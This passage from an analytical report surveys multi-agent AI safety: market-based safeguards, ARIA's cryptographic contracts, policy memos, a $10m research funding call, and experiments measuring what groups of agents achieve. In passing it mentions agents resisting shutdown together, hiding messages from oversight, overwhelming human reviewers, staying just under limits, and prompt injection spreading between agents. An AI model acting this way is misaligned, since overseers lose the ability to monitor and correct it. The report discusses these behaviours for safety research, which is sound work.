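| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Each agent needs certified resistance to attack and a shutdown mechanism that also stops any work it has delegated |
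| Monitoring and oversight | Catch what the rules did not foresee | Software searches the network for stable clusters of agents that might form an "intelligence core" |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Courts assign liability to a group of agents as they do to a company; insurers charge risky agents more |

Under market design, for example, Tomašev and colleagues would charge agents a fee for each entry they add to a shared database, calculated from how closely it resembles the existing ones. The fee would be high for an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and low for a new, checkable one. Without the fee, an agent could keep adding near-copies that make everybody else's searches slower and less accurate, and suffer no loss itself. Tomašev and colleagues concede that some databases need duplicates, so each market would need its own way of estimating what information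 is worth.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several other difficulties. A market that cannot affect the outside world is safe but nearly useless, and any channel to the outside could let a dangerous capability escape. They want people to approve consequential actions, but a capable group of agents could send more requests than people can read. Agents will also learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so they want to keep the limits secret and change them. This secrecy is in tension with one of their main reasons for preferring markets, that an overseer can regulate transparent interactions more easily than the hidden workings of a single mind. Regulators could still see everything, but an honest firm might never find out why the system had halted its agents.

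Competition is a more serious problem. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may lose business to a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates for which buyers would pay extra. This works only if buyers value the certified safety, and they may not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that markets spend too little on verification because firms gain from speed while much of the harm from unchecked work falls on others. It also warns that private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic harms of very capable systems, which would weaken the insurance measure in the fourth layer. Cleverer buyers would not necessarily help, because, as *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) points out, bad products drive out good ones precisely when buyers reason correctly about what they cannot see. In its simulation, the same agents gained or lost depending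 on the market's rules.

Somebody also has to run the directory of agents, hold the bonds and operate the stop button. Whoever gains control of these functions, whether a powerful company or the patchwork of agents itself, could switch the safeguards off or turn them against others. Tomašev and colleagues identify this risk but do not resolve it.

They do not dwell on a further gap. They are most worried about a general system emerging unplanned across networks nobody designed, but most of their safeguards work only on agents inside a designed market. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a spontaneous economy with open borders as much the same as agents simply taking part in the human economy. The owner of the café's agent could avoid the fees, bonds and delays by trading in the open economy instead. Unless governments required agents to use the designed market, or large buyers insisted on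 it, the agents most in need of supervision would have the strongest reason to stay outside it.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures do not yet exist in working form. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes the patchwork hypothesis seriously and proposes institutions for an economy of autonomous agents, gives some idea of how much work remains. Its design monitors single agents and pairs of agents but cannot detect a cluster that is turning into something more capable, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem.

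### Contracts without a referee

The third document comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. *Scaling Trust* (2026) starts from the transaction costs of dealing with strangers, which are the time and money people spend finding a partner, agreeing terms and making sure that each side keeps to them. If agents could do all this for almost nothing, people could make deals that are not worth the trouble today. In ARIA's example, a delivery van's agent pays residents' agents a few pence for the fumes the van brings into their street. Today no one would draw up a contract for so little money, so the council either closes the street or allows the pollution.

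ARIA says that to represent people in this way, agents need alignment (sharing their users' preferences), intelligence (being capable enough for the task) and coordination (being able to deal with others who have different aims and may be hostile). The industry is already working on the first two, so ARIA concentrates on coordination, where it believes it can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

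Most of the methods are cryptographic. Some let a computer calculate with encrypted data or prove that it ran a calculation correctly, and secure hardware can do similar things more efficiently but with weaker guarantees. For instance, the café's agent could prove to the roaster's agent that it has enough money for 18 bags without revealing how much more it could pay. ARIA also wants agents to be able to prove that they have deleted confidential information. It uses the word "contract" broadly, for any arrangement that holds both sides to what they agreed, including a security protocol that isn't a legal document.

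ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme divides an agent's job into four parts. The agent turns its user's vague wishes into a precise security policy, negotiates a common policy with the other side, chooses or designs a protocol that enforces it, and reports back with evidence that the user can check. One track of the programme builds open-source tools for these tasks, and another funds basic research. The third is the Arena, a site in the UK where, according to the programme page, agents will run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products. The *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) says that agents earn marks for finishing a task and for keeping to their security policy, while some entrants take part only to make the others break theirs. In February 2026, ARIA expected to open the Arena by the fourth quarter.

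The plan to separate coordination from alignment is practical because cryptography can guarantee that an agent did what it agreed to do, whatever its motives. But it can't guarantee that the agreement was good for the user or anybody else. If two coffee roasters' agents can make a contract that neither can break, they can use it to fix the price of beans without worrying about cheating, which often breaks up human cartels. The Foundation's test of differential progress was written for this kind of case, and it isn't obvious that binding contracts between agents would pass.

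ARIA lists steganographic communication, meaning messages that hide their true nature from oversight, among the things agents can do that people cannot. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, treat this kind of hidden coordination as a way for agents to evade monitoring. ARIA values privacy because it fears a future in which all agents deal through a few platforms that see everything and set the fees. It wants agents to make contracts without intermediaries. Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, want a central register that links every agent to its legal owner, a permanent log of transactions, and overseers who can stop trading. ARIA and Tomašev's institution are both partners in the 2026 call, but their documents differ on whether safety requires somebody who can see the whole system.

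ARIA has also moved away from some of the questions that concern other safety researchers. The February 2026 version of its thesis dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core research area, though game theory still appears in an appendix, and added work on agents that generate their own security protocols. This shifts the emphasis from predicting what agents will choose to verifying what they have done.

### Who does the work in laboratories and institutes

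Google DeepMind has a series of related projects on multi-agent safety. They include the paper on patchwork AGI, the work on agent economies, and Concordia, which the company maintains. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), a statement by the company, also cites recent research on "agent traps", which exploit the weaknesses of agents in hostile surroundings. Two of the company's scientists sit on the Foundation's board and several others advise the Foundation. The statement does not name a team for multi-agent safety, and in it the company says it has spent the past decade making individual models more capable and safe.

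Anthropic has published separate studies. Its researchers wrote most of the comparison between single agents and organisations by Shen and colleagues. In August 2026 its Frontier Red Team published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which tests how Claude agents coordinate, copy one another, handle false reports and respond to conflicting instructions. Anthropic writes that it has begun to study these interactions and is still very uncertain what they will look like at scale. Two substantial studies in one year might be the start of a programme, though the August study came from an existing group and does not mention a team formed for this work.

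There is too little evidence to classify OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, advises the Foundation, and Horvitz, a Foundation trustee, is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, but these are personal ties and show little about how either company organises its research. Meta is not a partner in the 2026 call and has nobody among the Foundation's listed trustees and advisers. This evidence neither documents nor rules out internal teams at the three companies.

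Much the same is true of the UK AI Security Institute, whose clearest public link to the field is that the Foundation's new chief executive was hired from there. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) reported in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* that government safety institutes were starting to develop ways to evaluate interacting agents, but did not name the institutes or say what they had produced. The Australian AI Safety Institute has something more definite to show, since its name is on the cover of the framework that outside researchers at the Gradient Institute wrote.

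### Arrival in policy

According to Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, who both work for the Foundation, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interactions between agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is backed by more than 30 countries, expanded its treatment of agents and found that their interactions add further risks. These texts establish that the problem exists, and two documents from the late summer of 2026 discuss who should do what about it.

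The Australian framework, published on 10 August, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common authority the agents are under. The café owner's team would be in the first tier, the online marketplace in the second and the open internet in the third. Reid and colleagues go through the failures and remedies in each tier and identify who could apply each remedy. The further an organisation moves from the first tier, the fewer remedies it can apply by itself. On the open internet, it may depend on public infrastructure that nobody has built.

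The framework is useful for thinking about a purchase or a deployment, and it is more practical than a list of risks. The department paid for it as a sequel to an earlier report on agents within one organisation, but it makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything. Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents. They leave out cases in which people break rules they had agreed to, which would exclude a lot of fraud.

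The second document appeared on 2 September. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* presents the results of a workshop that the Foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, during a conference on safe and ethical AI. *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the announcement of a follow-up seminar, puts the number of experts at 40. The memo sets out five areas for action:

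- Identify: give agents standard IDs and keep registers of models, so that investigators can trace an action to somebody responsible.
- Evaluate: test agents among other agents, including for conflict, collusion and manipulation by hostile parties.
- Monitor: watch deployed systems continuously and contain problems automatically, because people react too slowly.
- Report: collect incidents before they grow into wider failures.
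- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and the rules of public purchasing to reward careful behaviour.

Nearly all of this resembles the measures that Tomašev and colleagues had proposed nine months earlier, without the walled market. Leaving out the market makes the list easier to adopt, since a government could require incident reports without redesigning the economy. But it leaves the hardest part, enforcement, to others. An agent ID is of little use on the open internet unless other organisations check it, and automatic containment requires someone with the power to carry it out. The seminar, held eight days after the memo came out, addressed which actors should do which job.

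### How far it is a discipline

An academic discipline usually has its own questions, its own methods, places to publish and meet, permanent posts, and dependable funding. Multi-agent safety is strongest on the first of these. Single-model safety research does not answer whether a safety property of each agent carries over to a group, or how an overseer can notice that a group has gained an ability none of its members has. The vocabulary for these questions is still unsettled, and the Foundation's memo lists shared terminology among the things that multi-agent governance lacks.

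Multi-agent safety borrows most of its methods, chiefly from game theory, computer security and economics, just as epidemiology borrowed most of its statistics. A bigger weakness is that researchers have few agreed measurements. In its June 2026 statement, Google DeepMind says that tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in groups of agents do not yet exist. It also helps to fund a call for researchers to build realistic and reproducible test environments.

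The first Cooperative AI workshop took place in 2020 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and summer schools and online seminars came later. But the workshops are held at conferences that other groups run. The three documents behind the 2026 call are a foundation's technical report, a laboratory's paper and a funder's plan for its own programme, and all three institutions have a stake in the field's growth.

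Multi-agent safety has fellowships for doctoral students and a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, and ARIA intends to fund three research centres. A student who finishes one of the fellowships would still probably have to look for a permanent job in computer science, economics or a company's general safety team. Funding has come from very few sources. The Foundation relied mainly on one donor's pledge for its first five years, and its search for a chief executive who could find other donors suggests that it recognises the risk. On this evidence, multi-agent safety is a research programme backed by an institution, but it is too early to call it a discipline.

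## What the funders pay for and what they exclude

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA opened the joint call described in the previous section, offering up to $10 million for technical research on the safety of large populations of agents with different principals. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the call, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

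Applicants could ask for two sizes of award, each lasting one to two years. Tier 1 pays up to $300,000 for pilot studies and other exploratory work, and Tier 2 pays between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative projects. The partners may spend up to $10 million in total. At the maximum awards, that would fund 33 Tier 1 projects, ten Tier 2 projects, or a mix such as sixteen Tier 1 and five Tier 2 projects.

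Universities, research institutes and other non-profits anywhere in the world could apply. Companies could join a project but not lead one, and independent researchers needed an eligible non-profit to hold the money. Schmidt Sciences manages the applications. On projects it funds itself, it limits overheads to 10 per cent and normally pays one year at a time, with later payments depending on progress.

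The partners assess proposals on fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, likely impact, feasibility, the team and the cost. They also ask whether commercial interests would solve the problem anyway, so an applicant has to identify some failure of markets, coordination or incentives. A final criterion lets each funder weigh considerations of its own.

The partners planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026, but nobody appears to have named a recipient by 26 October. The Cooperative AI Foundation's index of posts had no entry about awards, and searches of news coverage and the wider web found no names. The call is the best evidence so far of what the money will fund.

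### Four clusters of questions

Schmidt Sciences publishes the research agenda, which has four clusters. A proposal can cover several clusters, but the partners prefer depth to breadth. They particularly stress testbeds, because without realistic shared environments researchers will find it hard to compare their results on anything else.

Small models trained to imitate a larger one might be able to stand in for frontier agents in testbeds. Simulating a market of 10,000 shoppers with the best available model may cost too much, but a cheaper substitute might behave differently. A team could test this by running a smaller market once with each kind of agent and checking whether prices settle at the same level.

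The cluster on the science of agent networks covers how a group's capabilities and stability change with its size, its diversity and the connections between its members. The partners are especially interested in sudden changes, which they call phase transitions. A single division gives the threshold for the overloaded service described earlier, which fails when the 34th shopping agent arrives. Nobody has a comparable formula for the size at which agents might start to divide up a harmful task or develop a private code.

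The cluster on agent infrastructure covers IDs, reputations, binding commitments and similar tools. One of its questions is how to update or revoke an agent's ID when the operator can copy, modify or merge the agent. If a marketplace catches the roaster's agent lying and revokes its ID, the marketplace then has to decide what to do about the agent's fifty copies, and about a copy with slightly different instructions. The partners want researchers to stress-test and strengthen existing protocols, such as Agent2Agent, and consider replacing protocols less practical once many people use them.

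One task in oversight and control is to trace a failure back to the agent, exchange or chain of delegation that caused it. This would be difficult for the café's misread order, because an investigator working for the café could read only one of the two logs. The partners want methods that work even when investigators can see only some of the records.

### Where the funders draw the border

The partners list ten kinds of work they will not fund. They give three general reasons: other channels already support the work, it concerns individual agents, or it falls outside the call's technical, system-level focus.

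The partners exclude work on single-agent safety, including defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent treats as an instruction. Work on attacks that pass between agents is eligible. For example, a filter that stops the café's agent from obeying an instruction hidden on a supplier's website would not qualify, but a study of how the same instruction spreads to forty other buyers' agents would. The partners also exclude methods for making an agent more cooperative if the researchers test the agent only alone or in a pair, so a test with just the café's agent and the roaster's agent would not be enough.

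Solutions that need a single overseer are excluded because they do not apply to agents with several principals. This directs funding towards systems that are only beginning to appear. That is a reasonable bet on the future, and companies that run their own teams of agents have reasons to pay for controlling them. But a project would probably be ineligible if it used a monitor that can stop any agent to fix the failures that Shen and colleagues found in their one-client consultancies.

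The partners also exclude work on toy systems, such as repeated games with a fixed payoff table, because it does not involve frontier agents in realistic conditions. They make an exception for researchers with a credible method of extending the results to agents that use language, tools and memory. They exclude purely conceptual, philosophical or policy work unless it has a technical element or a plausible route to implementation, and they do not fund research that aims to promote particular legislation.

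These rules might have excluded some of the work the call relies on. The partners cite Agrawal and colleagues on agents that coordinate to resist shutdown, but that paper's main result is about two idealised players with three options each. The taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues, one of the documents that inspired the call, is mostly conceptual. The partners may think the field now has enough theory and too few experiments, which would be a sensible reason to spend the next $10 million differently, even if the theory is unfinished.

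The partners exclude capability work when its main contribution is a system that performs better and the safety analysis is secondary, however the applicant describes it. This exclusion also covers general skill at cooperation, so the partners have made the Foundation's concern about dual-use skills an eligibility rule. They exclude commercial products because the money is philanthropic and they want to pay for work that markets would not do. They also turn down simple transfers of existing tools, such as a reputation system designed for people, if the applicant ignores that agents can be copied and act at machine speed. They exclude AI that helps people cooperate with one another because its main aim is not the safety of agents.

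The exclusion of power concentration is harder to defend. The partners accept that unequal ability to deploy capable agents is related to multi-agent safety, but call it a distinct agenda. Yet they will pay for tests of whether a group of agents accumulates resources and influence. If a supermarket has a thousand negotiating agents and a café has one, a researcher may not be able to understand the resulting market without considering who owns the agents. The partners give no practical reason for the exclusion, though one may be that projects on inequality could easily turn into policy work.

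### Work that may have no funder

Some of the excluded work could get funding elsewhere. ARIA accepts applications from companies of any size and hopes that industry will adopt the results, but it mainly funds people in the UK and requires them to release their software under open-source licences. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security prioritises projects that address power imbalances and protect vulnerable participants. It prefers practical systems to purely theoretical ones, so it covers only some of the excluded work.

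The Cooperative AI Foundation has also supported work that the joint call would reject. It gave the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute 373,000 Swedish kronor for a study, aimed at diplomats, of how interacting agents might threaten international security (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). It also gave $213,707 to a Harvard project that uses AI to support human negotiators in humanitarian crises. But in a list of opportunities published in late 2025, the foundation marked its research grants as closed, with a deadline of January 2025.

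This leaves some work with no obvious source of money. Legal research on which company is liable when two firms' agents fix prices is too far from engineering for the joint call and ARIA. Game theory research on small models of conflict is now less likely to get money from either, since ARIA has dropped AI game theory as a core area. General university funding may support this work, but it will have to compete with every other topic in law or economics.

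Maintenance is another likely gap. The call pays to build testbeds over one or two years, but a testbed for frontier agents will go out of date as new models appear. Somebody will have to keep updating it after the award ends, and proposals for maintenance are rarely exciting.

### How the sum compares

The funders reported the sums below. One funder is the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The last column includes only money that the funders' descriptions link to interacting AI agents.

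| Source of money | Total | Demonstrably multi-agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint call of June 2026 | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | £49.8 million (about $67 million) | £49.8 million |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 17 grants listed by July 2025 | About $3.7 million | About $2.3 million |
| Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI | No published total | Unknown |
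| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Unknown; two of the latest 11 projects |

ARIA's programme is by far the largest. All of it concerns agents that deal with one another, but much of it pays for useful tools rather than research into what could go wrong. An initial £8 million is for prizes in the Arena, including £1 million for each season's overall winner, and ARIA planned to spend £2–3 million on each of its three research centres. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams in the first group working on tools, including one that hides identifying patterns in robots' movements. Two theory teams are also starting, and their subjects include models that learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA chose all these teams under its own programme, not through the joint call.

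The two budgets may also overlap, because some of ARIA's contribution to the $10 million could come out of the £49.8 million. The partners have not said how much each will contribute, but Google DeepMind says the joint call advances the mission of Scaling Trust. Adding the two figures could therefore count some money twice.

The Foundation's own grants are much smaller. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists twelve grants since 2021, and its 2025 list adds five. The table's multi-agent figure excludes four of these because they mainly concern people, or AI systems dealing with people. One is a $500,000 Stanford project on how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. The other thirteen total roughly $2.3 million, a figure that is uncertain because the grants are in four currencies and some projects are mixed. Even so, if the partners spend the full $10 million, their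 single round will pay for more than four times as much multi-agent work as the Foundation's published grants did in over four years.

In 2024 the Foundation received just over 350 applications and funded three, for a total of £657,000, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* puts its grants to institutions at £1.8 million in 2023 and £750,100 in 2024. If the joint call attracted 350 applications, even 33 awards would leave more than nine in ten applicants unfunded.

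Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI programme could become an important source of funding for multi-agent safety. It offers awards of up to $1 million and of $1 million to $5 million or more, over one to three years. A single $5 million award would equal half the joint call's funding. But multi-agent risk is one subsection of a research agenda that also covers misalignment, evaluation and the oversight of superhuman systems, and Schmidt Sciences gives no figure for it, so the programme's contribution can't be counted yet.

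The AI Safety Fund gave its latest 11 recipients more than $5 million in total but did not say how much each received. Among them, the University of Toronto is studying how punishment regulates groups of language-model agents, and the Institute for Decentralized AI is working on ways to oversee networks of agents. If both received an average award, they would have about $0.9 million between them. The institute also has one of ARIA's tooling projects, which suggests that few organisations do this work.

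### A developer among the judges

Google DeepMind builds agents, and the joint call pays for research into how agents fail. The guidelines state that the parties supporting the call will consider the applications, but do not specify who votes or whether one partner can block a proposal. A developer in this position could favour proposals about problems that are unlikely to embarrass it, and would then not need to suppress any findings.

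The partners are less separate than the list of names suggests. Google DeepMind and Google.org belong to the same company. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, founded Schmidt Sciences, as the Russian news site Rambler points out in *Google вложится в исследование взаимодействий ИИ-агентов*, though this doesn't give Google control of it. In late 2025, two Google DeepMind scientists, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, made up a third of the Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees. Dafoe had chaired the board until that May, and, according to the Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, Graepel leads a Google DeepMind team working on what follows AGI. The trustees decide on all the Foundation's grants above £50,000, so if the Foundation applied its usual rules to the joint call, they would decide on most of the awards it paid for. ARIA, as a public body, is the most clearly separate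 partner.

Still, having several partners offers some protection. Schmidt Sciences runs the process, and the guidelines refer to "the specific party or parties" that will fund each project. This suggests that ARIA or Schmidt Sciences could pay for a proposal that Google DeepMind disliked, unless the partners have privately agreed otherwise.

The other reply is that the recipients will be independent. They will work at universities and non-profits, and Schmidt Sciences usually makes its awards as gifts and claims no ownership of the results. This protects a project well once it has begun, but it doesn't affect which projects are chosen or the agenda that shaped the proposals. In the infrastructure cluster, for instance, the call's example is Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced. The partners are inviting researchers to find flaws in it, which could embarrass Google, but they also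 steer applicants away from building a replacement. They have a good reason, since popular protocols are hard to displace, but the result also happens to suit Google.

Other funds have kept developers further from the decisions. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports a gift to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI said its money would not influence the existing selection process. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the gift at £5.6 million out of a total of more than £27 million. The assurance comes from OpenAI itself, but a government institute with an existing process is easier to trust than a panel on which the donor may sit.

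A fund can lose such distance when its manager changes. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally managed the AI Safety Fund. When the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had all put money into it.

Funders' advisers, like companies, can have conflicts of interest. Three of the Foundation's seven listed advisers (Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques) have led projects that it funded. This is hard to avoid when few people know the subject, and the usual remedy is for reviewers with a conflict to step aside. ARIA requires this in its own programme for any real or perceived conflict, but the published guidelines for the joint call contain no such rule.

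The concern is therefore much more about which questions get funded than about whether researchers will report their answers honestly. The partners could address much of it by publishing who assessed each award, who paid for it and who recused themselves. It would also be reassuring if some of the funded projects tried to make Google DeepMind's own agents fail, though with perhaps 20 projects in total, the absence of such a project would not prove much.

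## Measuring what a group of agents can do

Collective capability is what a group of agents can achieve together, compared with what its members achieve alone on equal resources. Measuring it therefore requires scores for both the group and its members working alone. Even in the shared testbeds that the joint call is meant to fund, researchers have to decide what to compare the group with, and this choice can reverse the result.

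Suppose ten agents share a message board and find 30 faults in a program in an hour. One agent working alone for an hour finds 5, a sixth as many. Ten agents that never communicate find 28 different faults between them in the same hour, so the message board added only 2. One agent working alone for ten hours finds 35, more than either group.

A test of collective capability therefore has five parts: a group (how many agents, built on which models, with which roles), a channel (such as a forum, private messages or files that all the agents edit), a task, an outcome measure and a comparison. There are four main candidates for the comparison. Tokens, in the table below, are the word fragments that language models read and write, and the usual measure of what a run costs.

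| Compare the group with | What it holds equal | What it means if the group does better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent making one attempt | The model and the task | Extra agents and extra spending help, perhaps without any cooperation |
| Independent agents in parallel | The number of agents and the time | Communication adds something to repeated attempts |
| One agent with the group's token budget | The spending | Dividing the work beats letting one agent work for longer |
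| One agent that holds all the information | The facts | This should rarely happen, because the informed agent is normally a ceiling |

### A search for software flaws

A study that Anthropic published on 13 August 2026 shows how much a group's measured performance depends on what it is compared with. The researchers gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find vulnerabilities (mistakes that an attacker could exploit) in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. For comparison, the researchers ran independent agents in parallel, each assigned a different section of code.

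With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group used about four times as many tokens, so the totals are not directly comparable. Per million tokens, the group found about 9.9 flaws (266/27) and the independent agents about 3.2 (21/6.5), so the group still leads by a factor of three. Its longer run doesn't explain this lead, because it found flaws at a roughly constant rate and would have found about 64 after 6.5 million tokens.

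A better explanation is that the two sets of agents searched different code. The researchers told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the group could search wherever it expected to find flaws most easily. About half of the 266 flaws the group found were outside the core. Counting only those inside it gives about 133 flaws, or 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this basis. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the independent agents' count of 21 would be compatible with a true rate between about 2.0 and 4.9 per million, if each find were an independent event.

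This correction is rough and probably goes too far, because it removes the flaws that the group found outside the core but still counts the tokens spent there against it. The original comparison favoured the group, since it included flaws found in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. A cleaner test would let 45 agents search anywhere without a forum. Any advantage the group still had would then come from communication and the reviewing it made possible, not from freedom to choose easy targets.

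Plotting flaws against tokens sampled, as Anthropic does, may also favour the group. "Tokens sampled" normally means the text that models generate. If it does here, the totals leave out the text that the agents read, and agents with a busy forum have more to read.

Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the methods are largely complementary. They are worth combining, since together they found 275 distinct flaws. But the group found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws (57 per cent), while the independent agents found under 5 per cent of the group's. A small overlap can also occur simply because the code contains many flaws and neither search came close to finding them all.

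Ecologists count fish the same way. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next. If all 21 of the independent agents' flaws were in the core, the estimate for the core would be 133 × 21/12, or about 230 flaws, of which the two searches together found about 142. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that is easy for one method to find is likely to be easy for the other, which inflates the overlap. To show that the methods are complementary, Anthropic would also need to run one method twice and check whether its two sets of findings overlapped more than the two methods' findings did, where 12 of the 21 were shared.

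The agents in the group built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search. It may, but the experiment doesn't yet show that coordination produced the group's lead. Changing the model also had a large effect. A group built on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

### Merging code without sharing it

Agents that search for flaws can work mostly independently, because a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil another's work, but agents that build a large program together have to coordinate. In a second experiment, Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Some groups organised themselves, some received a list of teams to form, and some had one agent as chief executive.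 The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow.

Because the games were all poor, the researchers compared the groups by how they worked. They first measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged into the main version. This share fell as groups grew, most steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents built on those models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents built on newer models merged most of theirs.

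That looks like progress in cooperation, but a second measure complicates it. Anthropic defines code sharing for one agent and one file as the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. It then averages over files, giving more weight to files of which the agent wrote a larger part. If w is the fraction of a file that the agent wrote, its score is

Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w,

with both sums running over all the files. An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores (0 + 0.09)/1.1, or about 0.08. An agent that wrote a tenth of each of five files scores 0.9.

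In groups built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the typical agent scored low on code sharing because it kept to files it had written almost entirely by itself. Its changes rarely conflicted with other agents' changes, so they merged easily. Ten agents building ten unrelated programs in one repository could have a perfect merged share without sharing any code. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merged share with fairly high code sharing.

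However, a low score can result from good practice. Good programmers often divide a project into parts with clear boundaries and put one person in charge of each. This requires careful agreement about the boundaries but would score close to zero. The formula also doesn't account for file size, so a file of ten lines can count as much as one of ten thousand. Code sharing helps explain a merge rate but doesn't measure whether the parts work together.

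A tester has to run the combined program to find out whether agents' separate changes work together. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of agents in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. Each agent received one developer's request for a change to the same code and, in the basic version, did not know that the other agent existed. Automated tests checked whether the combined code met both requests. In some pairs of tasks the two changes had to fit a common interface, and in others they competed for the same lines of code, although a single solution could satisfy both.

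A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded on 86 per cent of the tasks with a common interface and 62 per cent of the competing ones. Two agents working at the same time succeeded on 57 and 16 per cent. In more than half of the pairs' failures on the common-interface tasks, the changes merged without conflict but the program didn't work because the agents had chosen different names or data formats. The same model merged most of its changes in the game experiment.

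A message channel helped only a little, raising the figures to 63 and 20 per cent. Letting the second agent start after the first had finished raised them much more, to 77 and 54 per cent, with about the same number of tokens, but hundreds of developers cannot take turns on one codebase. *CooperBench* (2026) reports a similar drop, with success rates 30 per cent lower on average when two coding agents share a pair of tasks than when one agent does both.

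### When each agent knows something different

A group might be most useful when its members have different information, as the café's agent and the roaster's agent do. Psychologists study such groups with a task called a hidden profile. All the members know the same facts favouring the wrong choice, and each also has private facts that together point to the right one. The members don't know that their information differs.

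*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City's hotels are ready with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river has risen almost to the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know a different fact about a supply truck, and the two facts together imply that the tunnel to East Town is unsafe. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right answer, but each agent alone has good reason to reject it.

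In Anthropic's version, four agents discussed a decision with two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. The researchers ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often the right option won a majority. Groups built on Mythos 5 succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. Groups built on the other models succeeded 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts scored close to 100 per cent. If a tie counts as a failure, four agents voting at random would succeed 5 times in 16, or about 31 per cent of the time, so most of the other models' groups did little better than chance and some did worse.

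There is a mathematical reason to treat the single informed agent as a ceiling, which Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set out. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the informed agent can see, and M the messages that the members of a group exchange. If M depends only on C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) is the amount that knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. An agent that has C could always write out the group's messages for itself and draw the same conclusion, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as any discussion.

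Real models don't use their context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 per cent of the text in a question's context with random words, a single agent still did better than a chain of agents, but at 70 per cent the chain did better. The ceiling may also be unreachable in practice. If the facts belong to competing firms, no agent can hold them all unless a firm discloses its secrets. The gap between 85 and nearly 100 per cent then measures how much performance is lost by separating the facts, and replacing the group with one good agent could not close it.

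Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 65 tasks and 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. On average, groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all the information. Human groups had the same trouble on three of the tasks, where people were right 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion, 38.5 per cent after it, and 60.4 per cent when they had all the facts from the start.

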